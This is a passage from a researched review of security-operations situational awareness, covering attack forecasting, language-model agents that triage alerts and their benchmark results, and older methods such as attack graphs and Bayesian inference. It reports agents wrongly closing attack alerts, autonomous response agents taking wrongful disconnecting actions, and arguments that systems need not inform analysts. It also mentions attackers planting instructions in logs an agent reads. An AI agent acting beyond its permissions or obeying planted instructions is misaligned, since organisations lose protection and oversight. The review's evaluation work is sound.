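Tiresias forecasts only the next event, and not when it will occur. After each forecast, it receives the event that actually happened, so one mistake doesn't carry over into the next forecast. The machines averaged 176 events a day, or one every eight minutes, but an automated attack can cause several within seconds. A forecast may then give software enough time to block a connection, but an analyst wouldn't have time to read a warning.

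Shen and colleagues explain that most attacks seen in practice are automated scripts. In their main example, a script tried a series of known flaws in web servers and website software, and the Symantec product blocked every attempt. Tiresias can learn a script's usual steps from the thousands of machines the script has already attacked. An intruder choosing each step by hand inside one company leaves no such record. Tiresias also predicts rare events poorly and can't forecast a type of event that was absent from its training data.

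Băbălău and Nadeem (2024), in *Forecasting Attacker Actions using Alert-driven Attack Graphs*, tested forecasts on human attackers. Six student teams spent ten hours attacking the network of a fictional car company, and the researchers reduced the 331,554 alerts to 555 sequences of actions. Their model is a probabilistic automaton, a diagram of states with a probability for each move between them, rather than a neural network. It uses up to five actions to forecast the next one. A forecast counts as correct if the right attack stage is among the top three.

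| Method | Low severity | Medium severity | High severity | Unseen sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 59% | 3% | 8% | 37% |
| Most frequent next action | 86% | 19% | 3% | 50% |
| Standard automaton | 87% | 48% | 57% | 57% |
| Băbălău and Nadeem's best model | 88% | 55% | 58% | 68% |

Choosing the most frequent next actions works very well for low-severity steps but almost never for the severe ones that defenders most need to anticipate. The best model's lead over the standard automaton is small except on unseen sequences. There were only 19 of those, so the lead there amounts to about two sequences. In interviews, six analysts from a commercial security operations centre suggested that the forecasts would help them decide which incidents to handle first.

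More recent work often forecasts techniques from the ATT&CK catalogue, which are more general than one product's alerts. *DeepOP* (2025) trains a Transformer on sequences of techniques from published reports of real attacks, including about 2,200 from 2006 to 2024. It reports better results than an LSTM, a GRU and a Bayesian network. But analysts write such reports after an investigation, when they know most of the steps, while a live system has only the alerts that have arrived so far. *DeepOP* also uses written rules to group techniques into sequences, and one rule treats techniques that affect different machines as possibly separate attacks. In the stolen-password example, that rule could separate the login on the employee's computer from the theft on the file server.

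Singh, Dhanraj and Huang (2025), in *KillChainGraph*, also describe their system as forecasting attack paths, but its models mainly match text to techniques because they learn from the catalogue's written descriptions rather than from sequences of alerts. Simpler sequence models also remain in use. *Operationalizing Cybersecurity Governance for Mitigation Planning with Attack-Path Modeling and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a Markov model that can take varying numbers of earlier techniques into account.

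### Near-perfect accuracy on invented attacks

*Deep Recurrent Hidden Markov Learning Framework for Multi-Stage Advanced Persistent Threat Prediction* (Tijjani, Ghita and colleagues, 2026) reports the highest recent accuracy in predicting the stage of an attack, at 98.8% to 100%. Its system combines a convolutional network and an LSTM with a hidden Markov model, which assumes that the attack's stage can only be inferred from alerts. The neural networks turn the alerts into evidence about the current stage, and the system then predicts the next stage from a table of transition probabilities.

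Suppose there is a 0.7 probability that the attacker is setting up remote control and a 0.3 probability that they are already gaining administrator rights. If attackers move from the first stage to the second with probability 0.6 and stay in the second with probability 0.2, the probability that they will be gaining rights at the next step is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.48. When an alert is missing, the system applies the transition table twice. *PARD-SSM* (2026), tested on CICIDS2017 and UNSW-NB15, uses the same calculation to forecast several steps ahead.

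Tijjani and colleagues generated all 126,948 of their alerts from their own rules. Each of the 14 alert types belongs to only one of five stages, so an alert about Tor traffic always means that data is being removed. In the permitted sequences, remote control always follows entry, and the attacker then either gains more rights or removes data. The alert records also include a field for the inferred stage. A model that learns these rules can score close to 100% without any knowledge of real attackers. Their model also clearly outperforms a hidden Markov model alone only after four or more observations, when a five-stage attack may be nearly over.

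### Why attackers are hard to forecast

Electricity demand follows the time of day, the season and the weather. It combines the habits of millions of people, so individual surprises mostly cancel out. An intrusion may depend on one person's decision, with no others to average it against. The intruder could copy the records from the file server, create a new account there or wait for a week.

Prices are harder to forecast than demand because traders act on forecasts, and a forecast that repeats the last price is often hard to beat. But exchanges record every trade, so researchers have plenty of data and soon find out when a forecast was wrong. Records of complete attacks, by contrast, are scarce. Karunasingha and colleagues list this scarcity among the sources of uncertainty in attack forecasts, along with the gap between an attacker's goals and the low-level events on a computer, and errors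 that build up over longer horizons. If a model were right 82% of the time at each step and its mistakes were independent, it would get five steps in a row right only 37% of the time.

Attackers also respond to defenders. According to Tijjani and colleagues, skilled groups keep a contingency plan and switch to it when they think the defender can contain the original attack. Acting on a good forecast can therefore stop it from coming true. If the security team expects a theft and cuts the file server's outside connections, the intruder can't copy the records out. Nobody can then tell whether the forecast was right, and an automatic comparison with later events would count it as a mistake.

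## What do language models add to an analyst's understanding?

Analysts in a security operations centre often get too many alerts, with too little context, to work out what each one means. To help, many companies now offer language models (large neural networks trained to continue text) that search the logs for context and write up the results.

### Alert fatigue and the 99% figure

People who receive many mostly harmless alerts tend to stop paying attention to them, which researchers call alert fatigue. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) gives the example of the American retailer Target, where intruders stole customers' card data in 2013. A new $1.6 million detection system found the malware, and a team in Bangalore passed the alert to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action.

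The researchers surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21, from seven security operations centres. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools often raised false alarms, and two disagreed. The 99% in the title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of alerts that turn out to be harmless. It is not a measurement, and this share is not the false positive rate. One survey respondent found a real threat in every 100 alerts investigated, while another found 50 in every 200.

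It also doesn't mean that the detectors were wrong 99% of the time, because the interviewees distinguished false alarms from "benign triggers", where the detector correctly finds what it was designed to find but the activity has a legitimate reason. For example, a rule that detects outdated versions of Java raises many alerts at companies that knowingly still use them. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, later collected 115 million alerts from one centre over four years. Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026), in *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, cite Yang and colleagues for the claim that most alerts are benign triggers.

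More accurate matching won't remove benign triggers. An analyst has to know what is normal on that network to dismiss one safely. In one centre Alahmadi and colleagues visited, analysts investigated a flood of unusual traffic that came from a new security tool. The networking team sat next to them but hadn't told them about it. An assistant that gathers context could save much of this work, but only if somebody has recorded that context where the assistant can find it.

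### How an agent investigates an alert

An agent is a program that lets a language model use tools, such as a log search. The program sends the model the alert and a list of tools, and the model writes a request to use one. The program runs the request and adds the result to the model's input, and the model writes either another request or a final report. An agent's next search therefore depends on what the last one returned, whereas a provenance system applies the same analysis to every alert.

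Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, built an agent for the security operations centre of a large university. When an alert reports contact with a suspicious outside address, a typical investigation runs as follows:

1. The agent checks the address with services that track malicious sites.
2. It searches the centre's logs for the internal address that contacted the site at that time.
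3. It looks up which device was using that internal address, since the network lends addresses to devices temporarily.
4. It finds the device's registered owner.
5. It drafts a report with the evidence, a verdict and a recommendation, such as closing the case or taking action against the device.

Analysts who do this by hand spend most of their time copying values between browser tabs and little of it judging whether the activity is an attack. The university's agent can read records but not change anything, so a failed investigation wastes time but doesn't disrupt the network.

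### How well do agents investigate?

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on eight attacks simulated in the Microsoft cloud account of a fictional company. The records fill 57 tables, and the agent has to find out how they are organised. Each of the 589 test questions starts from one alert and asks for a detail connected with another alert, such as an account identifier. The agent has up to 25 turns to query the tables and answer.

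A correct answer scores 1. An agent that answers incorrectly can still earn 0.4 for finding the last step before the answer, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. If it finds both steps but not the answer, it scores 0.56. An agent can therefore average 0.6 while answering fewer than 60% of the questions correctly.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.293 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.338 |
| o3 | 0.456 |
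| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.487 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.582 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.606 |

Scores doubled between GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Opus 4.5 (late 2025), so the table is a poor guide to what the models of late 2026 can do.

The agents also depended heavily on earlier detection. In a separate test, GPT-4o scored 0.459 with alerts alone, 0.260 with both alerts and raw logs, and 0.213 with raw logs alone. This is partly because Wu and colleagues built the questions from the alert tables, but it also suggests that an agent may struggle with an attack that no detector has flagged.

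Deciding whether an attack happened is harder than answering questions about a known one. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) gave agents 1,247 alerts from a four-day recording, 225 of them from an attack. The agents had to search the surrounding records, then either close each alert or pass it to an analyst. (*Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, another recent benchmark, supplies the relevant traffic recording with each alert.) The researchers tested five common agent designs, all using GPT-4.1, and each wrongly closed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

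Many of these mistakes followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned any records, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. But a search can come back empty because the agent used the wrong machine name or time. Logs can also be missing. Antipov (2026) points out in *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга. Где кончается автономия и начинается риск* that if the network log never arrived, the agent can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server.

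In one design, having the model check its own decisions corrected 25 wrong ones but reversed 132 right ones. Tsegai and colleagues therefore built AIDA, a system that uses three models. The first gathers evidence and proposes a verdict, the second challenges that verdict without seeing the first's reasoning, and the third makes the decision or sends the alert back for more evidence. AIDA can close an alert only if it has positive evidence that the activity was harmless or has searched thoroughly enough. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and passed 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

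That is a large improvement, but the test may have been easier than it looks. Two rules about failed web requests produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones. A filter that forwarded every alert from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than AIDA. Nobody could have known to choose those rules in advance, but Tsegai and colleagues also designed AIDA after studying the other agents' mistakes on these same alerts. Results on other recordings would be stronger evidence.

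In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent recognised 97.1% of 475 real attacks and rejected 73.4% of 319 false alarms. The paper estimates that experienced analysts usually recognise 85% to 90% of attacks and reject 70% to 80% of false alarms. These ranges come from operational data, not from analysts who worked through the same cases, so the test doesn't show that the agent is better than people. The mix of cases is also unrealistic, since false alarms far outnumber attacks in practice.

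### What vendors report

Companies that sell these agents report better results, which are harder to check. TechIntelPro's *Simbian Benchmark Finds Frontier LLMs Fail at Cyber Defense* covers a benchmark from Simbian, one of these companies. None of the 11 general-purpose models passed, and the best, Claude Opus 4.6, found on average 46% of the evidence for each of the attacker's tactics. Simbian reports 95% accuracy for its own product at customers' sites. The two figures measure different things in different settings, so comparing them doesn't show how much better the product is.

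Dropzone AI, another vendor, ran a trial of its product with the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. The trial compared 148 analysts, some with the product and some without, on two alerts, one about cloud storage and one about failed logins. Dropzone AI (2025) reports that analysts with the product were 22% to 29% more accurate. The control group makes this better evidence than a customer's testimonial, but two alerts are a small sample of an analyst's work.

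Users are less enthusiastic. Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks* (2026) reports a survey of 536 professionals by SANS, a security training organisation, in which 63% of practitioners saw significant shortcomings in AI that detects or responds to threats, well above the share a year earlier. They complained of false alarms, missed new threats and confident but wrong answers. The question covered all kinds of AI, not just language-model agents.

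### What analysts do with the output

Analysts have mostly used language models for smaller tasks than whole investigations. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) summarises a study by CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, of 3,090 queries that 45 analysts sent to GPT-4 over ten months. The largest share of queries (31%) concerned understanding or writing commands, and 22% concerned writing and editing text. An analyst who asks what an unfamiliar command does may well understand the alert better, but the figures don't measure how often that happened.

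The university study followed whole investigations. Its analysts chose to use the agent on 108 cases, and Banstola and colleagues compared each draft with the report the analyst filed.

| Part of the agent's draft | Cases where the analyst kept it |
|---|---|
| Some or all of the text | 98 (91%) |
| Verdict | 72 (67%) |
| Recommended action | 74 (69%) |

The gap between the first row and the other two shows that the agent assembled the facts, which belong to perception, while analysts often supplied the comprehension themselves. The agent was uncertain in 40 cases, and analysts closed 26 of those as harmless. Fifteen of the 26 involved a tunnelling service that hides where traffic is going. This would be suspicious in many companies, but the analysts knew that students often use such services on their own devices, which was not recorded in any database available to the agent.

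At first, analysts brought the agent only three cases in more than four weeks because, although its search results were correct, they couldn't tell a real result from one the model had made up. Banstola and colleagues then added screenshots of the original web pages, and analysts used the agent on 105 cases over the next two months. The most active users saved an estimated 30% to 50% of their time, although this figure relies on their own estimates of how long the work takes by hand.

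The study can't show how accurate the agent was, because the analysts had seen its verdict before giving their own. In 26 cases, they deleted the agent's statement that it was uncertain. They may have known more than the agent did, but anyone who later read the report wouldn't know that it had expressed doubt.

Practitioners in other organisations make a similar distinction between gathering facts and judging them. *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (Thurner, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 25 people from 17 organisations who had used language models. Most of them valued the models for routine work such as reports but rejected them for detecting attacks or analysing incidents. Their main worry had shifted from false alarms to attacks a team might miss by relying too much on a model.

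### Testing whether people understand

Endsley devised a direct test of understanding, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT). While participants work on a realistic simulation, the researchers stop it at unpredictable moments, blank the screens, and ask questions about the situation at that moment. They then compare the answers with what was happening in the simulation.

In the stolen-password example, they might ask:

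- Perception: which machines has this account logged in to during the past hour?
- Comprehension: is the account's owner the person using it?
- Projection: which server is the intruder likely to use next?

If analysts with a language model answered more of these questions correctly than analysts without one, that would be good evidence that the model improved their situational awareness. Asking them how well they understood the situation would be weaker evidence, because people can feel sure and be wrong. However, SAGAT's pauses interrupt the work, and its questions may hint at what to watch. It also tests memory, though an analyst who can look up the account's logins in seconds may have no reason to memorise them.

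Security researchers rarely test for understanding in this way. The language model trials in this section measure verdicts, speed or the quality of reports. Moosmann and colleagues searched 257 documents for studies in which working analysts had to judge alerts and explain their decisions. They found only one, which involved four analysts.

They then ran a study with 12 analysts at a European centre, using six sets of real alerts from that centre. The analysts correctly judged whether an alert was a false alarm 83% of the time, but only 39% of their explanations gave the actual cause. Neither their experience nor their confidence predicted how well they explained their decisions. The study shows that counting correct verdicts can greatly overstate comprehension, especially when half of all random guesses would be right. For example, one set of alerts came from the company's own vulnerability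 scanner, and an analyst could correctly dismiss them without knowing that the scanner had caused them. The study did not use SAGAT or test a language model.

### Explaining a detector's score

Comprehension is harder still when an alert comes from a deep network that gives only a score. Feature attribution is meant to explain the score by dividing it among the inputs. SHAP, a widely used method, does this with the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a payoff among players. The method adds the features in every possible order and averages how much each one changes the score. A feature that hasn't been added yet takes a typical value from a set of background traffic.

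Suppose a detector uses only byte and packet counts, and it gives a flow a score of 0.8. With typical values for both, the score would be 0.1. Using the flow's real byte count with a typical packet count raises the score to 0.6, and using its real packet count with a typical byte count raises it to 0.5.

- Bytes add 0.5 if they come first (0.6 − 0.1) and 0.3 if they come second (0.8 − 0.5), so their share is 0.4.
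- Packets add 0.4 if they come first and 0.2 if they come second, so their share is 0.3.

The shares add up to 0.7, the difference between 0.8 and 0.1. But they depend on the background traffic. Suppose the researchers take it from the hours when backups run and large transfers are normal. The four scores might then be 0.5 with typical values, 0.55 with the real byte count, 0.75 with the real packet count and 0.8 with both. Bytes now get 0.05 and packets 0.25, so the main reason given for the alert has changed, although the flow and the detector are the same. Random sampling can also change an explanation. LIME, another common method, fits a simple model to randomly altered copies of the input, so two runs on the same alert can give different explanations.

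Even a stable attribution only explains why the detector gave its score and doesn't explain the event itself. A language model can turn the attribution into a readable paragraph, but the paragraph adds no evidence unless the model also looks up what the machine was doing.

### When the model is wrong

A readable explanation can also make a wrong verdict more convincing. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) tested this in Microsoft's trial of its own product. The agent sorts emails that employees have reported as possible phishing, meaning attempts to trick them into giving away passwords or running malware. Bono randomly assigned 167 analysts to work with or without the agent, and each judged 25 emails.

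In the product's normal workflow, the agent closes the emails it classifies as harmless and shows analysts only the rest. This way, analysts with the agent found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as analysts without it, and their F1 rose from 0.53 to 0.93. These figures assume that the agent makes no mistakes, which was true for the 93 emails in the sample. In a more pessimistic scenario, with a less accurate agent and more malicious emails, analysts with the agent found 3.1 times as many per minute. About 83% of the gain in speed came from analysts having fewer emails to read, not from the agent's verdicts or explanations.

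Bono also planted mistakes by giving some malicious emails a "harmless" verdict and a plausible reason that would fit a harmless email. In this part of the trial, analysts checked every email, including those the agent would normally have closed.

| The agent's mistake | Analysts misled, with the agent | Same error, without the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious email called harmless | 46% | 17% |
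| Harmless email called malicious | 54% | 48% |

The first difference is large and unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.001), but the second could easily be. Analysts with the agent had been told that 5% of its "harmless" verdicts were wrong, yet they missed nearly half of these emails. Each saw only one such email, always in the later part of the queue among others that the agent called harmless, so its position may explain some of the effect.

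The trial covers one task and one product, and similar experiments are rare. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) notes that few studies have tested how the presentation of a model's confidence affects whether analysts escalate an alert.

### Should the system act alone?

Bono draws the opposite lesson from these results. If analysts usually agree when the agent calls an email harmless, having them check it adds little, so the agent should close it alone. Mike Nichols of the security company Elastic similarly argues in SiliconANGLE's *Alert Zero and the AI-powered SOC* (2026) that only confirmed threats should reach analysts. Taken further, this reasoning implies that a system able to stop attacks by itself doesn't need to inform anyone. People already accept this from spam filters, whose mistakes usually do little harm and are easy to reverse.

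But even distracted analysts catch some of the agent's mistakes. In Bono's trial, analysts with the agent confirmed 88% of the malicious emails it had flagged and caught 54% of those it had wrongly labelled harmless. If the agent flags 80% of malicious emails and closes the rest, the team finds 0.8 × 0.88, or about 70%, of them. If analysts also check the emails that the agent would have closed, they find 0.8 × 0.88 + 0.2 × 0.54, or about 81%, but they have to read many more emails. A less time-consuming option might be to give analysts a sample of the closed emails without the agent's verdict, since analysts without the agent missed only 17% of malicious emails.

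Mistakes do more harm when the system can also disconnect people or machines. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) simulated responses to 73 attack cases over two days.

| | Analyst reviews every alert | Agent acts when at least 80% confident |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 32 | 17 |
| Median time to contain | 28.7 minutes | 8.9 minutes |
| Reviews by analysts per day | 76 | 6 |
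| Wrongful actions per day | not reported | 2 of 16 |

Speed matters if an intruder can copy the customer records within ten minutes. But the agent contained only about half as many attacks, because it closed the alerts on some of those it failed to contain. One of its wrongful actions cut off an engineer during an incident. Requiring 95% confidence reduced wrongful actions only from 2 to 1.3 a day.

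Antipov suggests letting agents investigate freely within set permissions, with tighter limits on their ability to block systems or close cases. This seems sensible because a wrongly closed case may never be reviewed, while a failed search wastes only a little time. An attacker may also cause the agent to make errors by planting instructions in the logs it reads.

When a system that works alone makes a mistake, no analyst knows enough about the situation to notice. If the agent wrongly closes the alert about the 3 a.m. login, nobody will be watching the file server when the copying starts. The team will have to reconstruct the attack later from whatever logs remain.

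## How do deep networks compare with other ways of building situational awareness?

Researchers built software for situational awareness long before deep learning was practical. Much of it relies on experts' knowledge of attacks, or on a map of the network and its flaws, instead of learning from recorded activity. These methods can show some things that a trained detector can't, such as which flaw to fix first.

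In their 2019 review, Li and colleagues tested several other methods of building situational awareness on the network of a medium-sized software company with about 100 developers, a public web server, and an internal development server that held all the source code. The review divides the process into five stages: collecting data, representing the network as a model, putting numbers into the model, solving it, and using the result to predict trouble and choose defences. In most of the older methods, people design the model and supply many of its numbers. A deep network learns both from examples, so it needs many of them.

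### Rules and correlation

A correlation rule links events that experts know may belong together. For the stolen password, a rule might raise one incident instead of two alerts if an account logs in from a new address and the same computer contacts an unfamiliar server within an hour. Rules can also take the target into account. Zhang and colleagues describe a system that reduces false alarms by checking alerts against the network's vulnerabilities and assets. For instance, an alert about an attack on the Apache web server matters little if the target doesn't run Apache.

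An analyst can read a rule and see exactly why it raised an alert, but somebody has to write the rule first, and general rules may fit a particular network badly. In *DeepWeave*, Saad, Bardhi and colleagues (2026) ran the rule-based detector Suricata on a public recording of attacks. With a free, widely used set of rules, its F1 was 0.449. Adding rules based on published descriptions of those attacks raised the F1 to only 0.624, and in both cases Suricata flagged about 28% of the harmless traffic.

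### Attack graphs

An attack graph shows what an intruder could do, unlike a provenance graph, which records what happened on a computer. Software builds the attack graph from a list of machines, the connections allowed between them and the known flaws on each. One step in the graph might be that an intruder who controls the web server can exploit the file-transfer service on the development server. The outcome of each step is the starting point for others.

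Li and colleagues found nine routes to the company's development server, in three groups. The company could block a whole group by fixing any one of its weak points, but it had to block all three groups to protect the server. The groups had three, three and four weak points, so the company could choose the cheapest from a list of 3 × 3 × 4 = 36 combinations of fixes, which a detector trained on traffic can't produce.

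The main difficulty with attack graphs is their size. In early ones, each node was a complete state of the network. Twenty true-or-false conditions give 2²⁰ states, or over a million, and a real network has far more conditions. Later graphs avoid much of this "state explosion" by giving each condition or attack step its own node. They still leave out any flaw that nobody has discovered, and they go out of date when someone installs a program or changes a firewall.

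Petri nets are related diagrams that separate conditions from the events that change them, which suits attacks whose steps happen in parallel. In the company's Petri net, three routes led to the same condition, with probabilities of 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16, 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. The method used the highest, 0.35. But if an intruder can try all three routes and their outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.84 × 0.65 × 0.92 = 0.50.

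### Bayesian networks on attack graphs

A Bayesian attack graph takes all the routes into account. Each node has a probability that depends only on the nodes leading directly to it, called its parents. *Gotta Catch 'em All* (2023), a paper on combining vulnerability scores, gives the general formula, in which the probability of any combination of nodes is a product:

*p*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = *p*(*x*₁ | parents of *x*₁) × … × *p*(*x*ₙ | parents of *x*ₙ).

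The graph uses an AND rule when an attack step needs all of its parents, and usually a "noisy-OR" rule when any one parent is enough. Noisy-OR combines the routes using the same method that gave 0.50 for the Petri net.

Suppose there is a 0.3 probability that an intruder controls an employee's computer and, independently, a 0.2 probability that an intruder controls the web server. An attack on the file server succeeds with probability 0.6 from the employee's computer and 0.5 from the web server. The probability that the file server is compromised is then

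1 − (1 − 0.3 × 0.6) × (1 − 0.2 × 0.5) = 1 − 0.82 × 0.90 = 0.262.

Now a detector raises an alert on the file server. *Efficient Attack Graph Analysis through Approximate Inference* (2016) adds alerts to the graph using the detector's detection and false alarm rates. If this detector raises an alert on 80% of compromised servers and 10% of safe ones, Bayes' rule gives

0.262 × 0.8 ÷ (0.262 × 0.8 + 0.738 × 0.1) = 0.74.

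The same rule also works backwards along the graph, so an alert on one machine changes the estimates for the machines that lead to it.

| Machine | Probability of compromise before the alert | After the alert |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's computer | 0.30 | 0.58 |
| Web server | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| File server | 0.26 | 0.74 |

An analyst should therefore check the employee's computer next. The analyst can also use the graph to compare fixes. Before the alert, closing the route from the web server would have cut the file server's risk from 0.26 to 0.18, while closing the route from the employee's computer would have cut it to 0.10.

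These results depend on probabilities that are hard to obtain. If the probability that an attack from the employee's computer succeeds is 0.3 instead of 0.6, the file server's initial risk falls from 0.26 to 0.18. Researchers often derive these probabilities from CVSS, although *Exact Inference Techniques for the Analysis of Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2015) notes that CVSS scores estimate a flaw's impact, not its chance of being exploited. The paper favors the part of CVSS that measures how difficult a flaw is to exploit. That measure is more relevant, but flaws that are easy to exploit aren't necessarily exploited often.

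Ordinary Bayesian networks can't contain loops, although an intruder can move from one machine to another and back. *Cyclic Bayesian Attack Graphs* (2020) offers a method that allows loops but needs more computation to handle them. For a graph of 1,000 nodes with at most ten parents each, the method takes on the order of 10,000 steps without loops and 210,000 if a fifth of the nodes lie on a loop.

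### Hidden Markov models

An attack graph shows where an intruder could go, and a hidden Markov model estimates which stage of the attack the intruder has reached. The model uses the table of transition probabilities used in forecasting and a second table that gives the probability of each alert at each stage.

Take a computer that is either safe or compromised, with a 0.10 probability that it is compromised now. Each hour, a safe computer becomes compromised with probability 0.05, and a compromised one stays that way with probability 0.9. Before any new evidence, the probability for the next hour is 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.05 = 0.135. An alert occurs in 60% of compromised hours and 10% of safe ones, so if one arrives, the probability rises to

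0.135 × 0.6 ÷ (0.135 × 0.6 + 0.865 × 0.1) = 0.48.

A second alert an hour later would raise it to 0.84, and an hour without one would lower it to 0.28. This handles repeated weak evidence sensibly and takes little computing power, but the model assumes that the next stage depends only on the current one. Li and colleagues warn that intruders' decoys and hidden steps can distort the statistics, so that the model gives too much weight to an unimportant event or misses a crucial one.

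### Combining sensors that disagree

Dempster-Shafer evidence theory combines the outputs of several sensors. Zhang and colleagues mention a system that uses it to merge data from two kinds of firewall and an intrusion detection system. Unlike ordinary probability, the theory allows part of the belief to stay uncommitted. A sensor's output might assign 0.8 to "attack", 0.1 to "harmless" and 0.1 to "either", where the last value is belief that the evidence doesn't divide between the two.

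Dempster's rule combines the outputs of two sensors by multiplying each belief from one by each belief from the other. The sensors may disagree, as when a sensor on a server rates an activity as very likely an attack and a network sensor rates it as probably harmless.

| | Network sensor: attack, 0.2 | Network sensor: harmless, 0.7 | Network sensor: either, 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Server sensor: attack, 0.8** | Attack, 0.16 | Conflict, 0.56 | Attack, 0.08 |
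| **Server sensor: harmless, 0.1** | Conflict, 0.02 | Harmless, 0.07 | Harmless, 0.01 |
| **Server sensor: either, 0.1** | Attack, 0.02 | Harmless, 0.07 | Either, 0.01 |

The conflicting products add up to 0.58. The rule discards them and divides everything else by the remaining 0.42:

- Attack: (0.16 + 0.08 + 0.02) ÷ 0.42 = 0.62.
- Harmless: (0.07 + 0.01 + 0.07) ÷ 0.42 = 0.36.
- Either: 0.01 ÷ 0.42 = 0.02.

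The final figures favour an attack, but they no longer show that more than half of the evidence was contradictory. The contradiction may mean that one sensor is broken, so an analyst might care more about it than about the 0.62.

When sensors conflict more strongly, the rule can give absurd results. Suppose one sensor assigns 0.99 to an intrusion and 0.01 to a backup, while another assigns 0.99 to a software update and 0.01 to a backup. The backup is the only explanation to which both assign any weight, so the rule treats it as certain, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. The rule also assumes that the sensors are independent. Two detectors that read the same flow records may make the same mistake, and combining their outputs would then make a wrong conclusion look well supported.

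### Fuzzy methods and game theory

Fuzzy methods replace sharp thresholds with degrees. An expert might decide that 20 failed logins an hour are not "high" at all and that 60 are fully "high", so 50 are high to a degree of 0.75. Suppose outgoing traffic is high to a degree of 0.4. A rule that requires both failed logins and traffic to be high usually takes the smaller figure, so it rates the risk as high to a degree of 0.4. A rule with a fixed threshold of 60 failed logins would not have triggered at 50. The 0.75 comes from the expert's scale and isn't the probability of an attack. Li and colleagues conclude that fuzzy sets are mostly useful for handling uncertainty at one point in a larger analysis. They make the same criticism of rough sets, a related method that finds patterns in incomplete data.

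Game theory adds an attacker who responds to the defence. Suppose a team can closely monitor either its file server or its web server, and monitoring a server stops any attack on it. The team loses 10 if an attack on the file server succeeds and 4 if an attack on the web server succeeds. If it always monitors the file server, the attacker chooses the web server and the team loses 4. If it monitors the file server with probability *q* and the web server otherwise, its expected loss is 10(1 − *q*) from an attack on the file server and 4*q* from an attack on the web server. These are equal when *q* is 0.71, and the expected loss is then 2.86 whichever server the attacker chooses. The team therefore does best by choosing at random with these probabilities, a strategy it could not get from a forecast based on past traffic.

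The calculation requires costs for every outcome, and the defender has to guess the attacker's costs. If an attack on the file server actually costs 20, the team should monitor the server 83% of the time. The theory also assumes that attackers choose rationally, but an automated script tries the same flaws whatever the defender does.

### Comparing the methods

The two tables below describe typical systems, and individual designs can differ.

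| Method | Main inputs | Labelled attacks | Unseen attacks | Layout and known flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | Alerts and logs | Not needed | Only if they fit a rule | If included in the rules |
| Attack graphs | Machines, connections, flaws | Not needed | New routes through known flaws | Essential |
| Bayesian attack graphs | The same, plus probabilities and alerts | Helpful for setting probabilities | New routes through known flaws | Essential |
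| Hidden Markov models | Alerts in order | Helpful for setting probabilities | Poor if the stages are different | Rarely used |
| Evidence theory | Output of several sensors | Depends on the sensors | Depends on the sensors | Only through the sensors |
| Fuzzy methods | Measurements and experts' scales | Not needed | Only if the measurements change | Possible input |
| Game theory | Possible moves and their costs | Not needed | Only moves in the model | Often used |
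| Deep networks | Large amounts of traffic or logs | Needed by classifiers | Anomaly detectors find some | Usually not used |

| Method | Explanation | Large networks | Upkeep and response to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | The exact conditions met | Fast | Experts edit the rules |
| Attack graphs | The whole route | Difficult | Scan again and rebuild |
| Bayesian attack graphs | The route, with probabilities | More difficult | The same, but alerts update it at once |
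| Hidden Markov models | The likely stage | Fast with few stages | Estimate the tables again |
| Evidence theory | Each sensor's contribution | Fast with few hypotheses | Check how reliable the sensors are |
| Fuzzy methods | Readable rules | Fast | Experts adjust the scales |
| Game theory | Why a strategy pays | Difficult | Revise the costs and solve again |
| Deep networks | A score, unless another tool explains it | Fast after training | Collect new data and retrain |

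Li and colleagues rated the models on nine qualities, and none did well on more than five. They give no common accuracy figure, which would be hard to define because the methods produce different kinds of output, such as a list of routes, a probability or an index. They criticize the field for lacking meaningful comparisons of how well its methods work.

In their trial, however, a hierarchical model, which adds up weighted scores for services and machines, showed a rise in risk at about 17:30 each day, when staff were filling in their work logs, which involved a lot of outside access. The model could not distinguish this routine from danger, and its weights were subjective estimates, made without the pairwise comparisons of the analytic hierarchy process. According to the review, pattern recognition by machine learning was also far from practical use, because it took too much computation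 and gave no evidence for its conclusions. The objection about computation is out of date, but many detectors still give no evidence for their conclusions.

Deep networks and older methods often complement each other. A flow detector may flag an attack on a web server, and an attack graph shows which machines the intruder could reach from there.

### Do deep networks beat decision trees?

Deep networks can be compared directly with other methods on detection alone, where their strongest competitors also learn from data. A random forest trains many decision trees on random parts of the data and combines their predictions. Boosting trains trees one after another, each correcting the errors of those before it.

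Many papers compare models by listing published scores. *Hyperparameter Tuning-Based Optimized Performance Analysis of Machine Learning Algorithms* (2025), for example, reviews one hybrid network with 97.75% accuracy on a 2018 dataset and another with 98% on a 1999 dataset. We can't tell from these scores which network is better, because they come from different datasets. In a controlled comparison, every model uses the same data, prepared and split into training and test sets in the same way.

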